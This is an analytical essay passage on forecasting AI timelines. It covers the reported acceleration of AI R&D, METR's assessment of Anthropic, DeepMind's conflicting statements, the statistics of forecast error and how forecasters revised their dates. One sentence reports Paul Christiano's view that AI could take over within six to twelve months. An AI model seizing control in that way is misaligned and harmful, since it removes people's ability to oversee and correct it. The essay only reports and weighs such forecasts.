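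A lasting speed-up shortens long forecasts by more years than short ones. At 1.7 times the old pace, 24 years of progress takes 14 years, and four years takes about two years and four months. These adjustments apply only to forecasts that did not already allow for the speed-up. If the speed-up grows, both dates come even sooner. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent such growth.

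The evidence is hard to check. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations.

Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of its own progress. According to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (October 2026), the company reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and it credited an unusually strong model to more computing power and organisational investment. But "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (The News International, November 2026) reports that its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu,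 called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview published on 29 November. Perhaps the situation changed within weeks, or perhaps AI can contribute a great deal to progress even when the pace hasn't risen. Engineers have used computers to design better chips for decades, for example, and the steady trend in chip costs already includes that help.

The hindcasts cover technologies that people were already making, such as batteries, satellites and fax machines, so they can't show how long something as unprecedented as general AI will take. This is the broadest objection to using the record for AI timelines. But the audits also measure how well people forecast, and they find ranges that are too narrow and dates that depend on loose wording across very different subjects. There is no obvious reason for forecasters to lose these faults when the subject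 is harder. If the objection succeeds, it removes a reason for confidence in any particular date, whether 2027 or 2050.

### Doubt moves dates both ways

A simple calculation shows that wide uncertainty is no reason to think that advanced AI is not coming soon, or to treat it as near because it could come at any moment. People sometimes draw one of these conclusions from the poor record of forecasts. The calculation again treats errors as ratios. Because 24 years is six times 4 years, the two columns are always the same.

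| Forecasts are typically wrong by | Chance that a 24-year forecast comes true within 4 years | Chance that a 4-year forecast takes more than 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| A factor of 3 | 5% | 5% |
| A factor of 6 | 16% | 16% |

The two pooled studies imply factors close to those in the first and last rows. Someone who learns that such forecasts are unreliable has reason to widen their range of dates for general AI, but not to change their central date. If they expect it in 2050, they should give 2030 a higher probability than before, and the same applies to 2050 if they expect it in 2030.

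Giving up on forecasts doesn't produce a neutral answer. Spreading the probability evenly over the next 50 years puts 8 per cent on the next four, while spreading it over 500 years puts 0.8 per cent there. Both spreads seem to assume nothing about timing, but they would justify very different plans.

Moving the central date requires evidence that forecasts err in a particular direction, and for AI that direction has changed. The promises of the 1950s and 1960s were decades too early, but most forecasts of benchmarks and mathematics since 2021 have been too late. In 2025 the institute's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is about 4 per cent a year if spread evenly, and this happened in 2026. This is a reason to bring forward forecasts about mathematics, but a weaker reason to bring forward a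 milestone that includes every office job, because computers can't check most office work.

### When the median moves

Eli Lifland's forecasts show how much one careful forecaster's dates can change. When he helped write the scenario "AI 2027", his median for AI that outperforms human programmers was 2030. In April 2026, he moved his median for a similar but slightly easier milestone from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November, he and his colleagues thought AI would probably replace researchers as well as programmers in 2027.

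Even a good forecaster who gives an event a 50 per cent chance has to change that forecast eventually, because it will end at 0 or 100. If they use evidence well, the squares of all their changes should add up to 0.25 on average, which is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5). A move from 50 to 80 per cent adds 0.3², or 0.09, so they should make fewer than three moves of that size, on average, before the answer is known. A forecaster who makes many more is probably overreacting to news.

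A surprise is more worrying when the forecaster had almost ruled it out. In August 2026 even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. If METR's estimate is right, the model's range was probably too narrow even three months ahead. The forecasters had tried to allow for such mistakes. One of them, Brendan Halstead, cut the model's 70 per cent chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 to 60 per cent because of factors the model might have missed (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). That adjustment shifted his forecast towards later dates, but METR's estimate points to a larger speed-up than the model expected.

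The project revised its comparison of events with "AI 2027" in the same way. It first estimated that progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and by July 2026 it had raised this to about 75 per cent. In November it calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

The institute's panel changed its views much less. In two surveys nine months apart, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39, and about three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer. This stability could come from good judgment or from slow reactions. The comparison also isn't fair, because the panel answered in the spring, before the mathematical results and METR's report.

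Several other forecasters shortened their timelines in November. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of these revisions followed the same report on one company. If METR overestimated the speed-up, the forecasts that rely on its estimate will share the error.

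If two surveys give different median dates for the same event, at least one date must be wrong by half the gap between them or more, whenever the event happens. Between 2022 and 2023, the surveyed researchers moved their median date for machines that outperform people at every task from 2060 to 2047, so at least one of those dates will be off by six and a half years or more.
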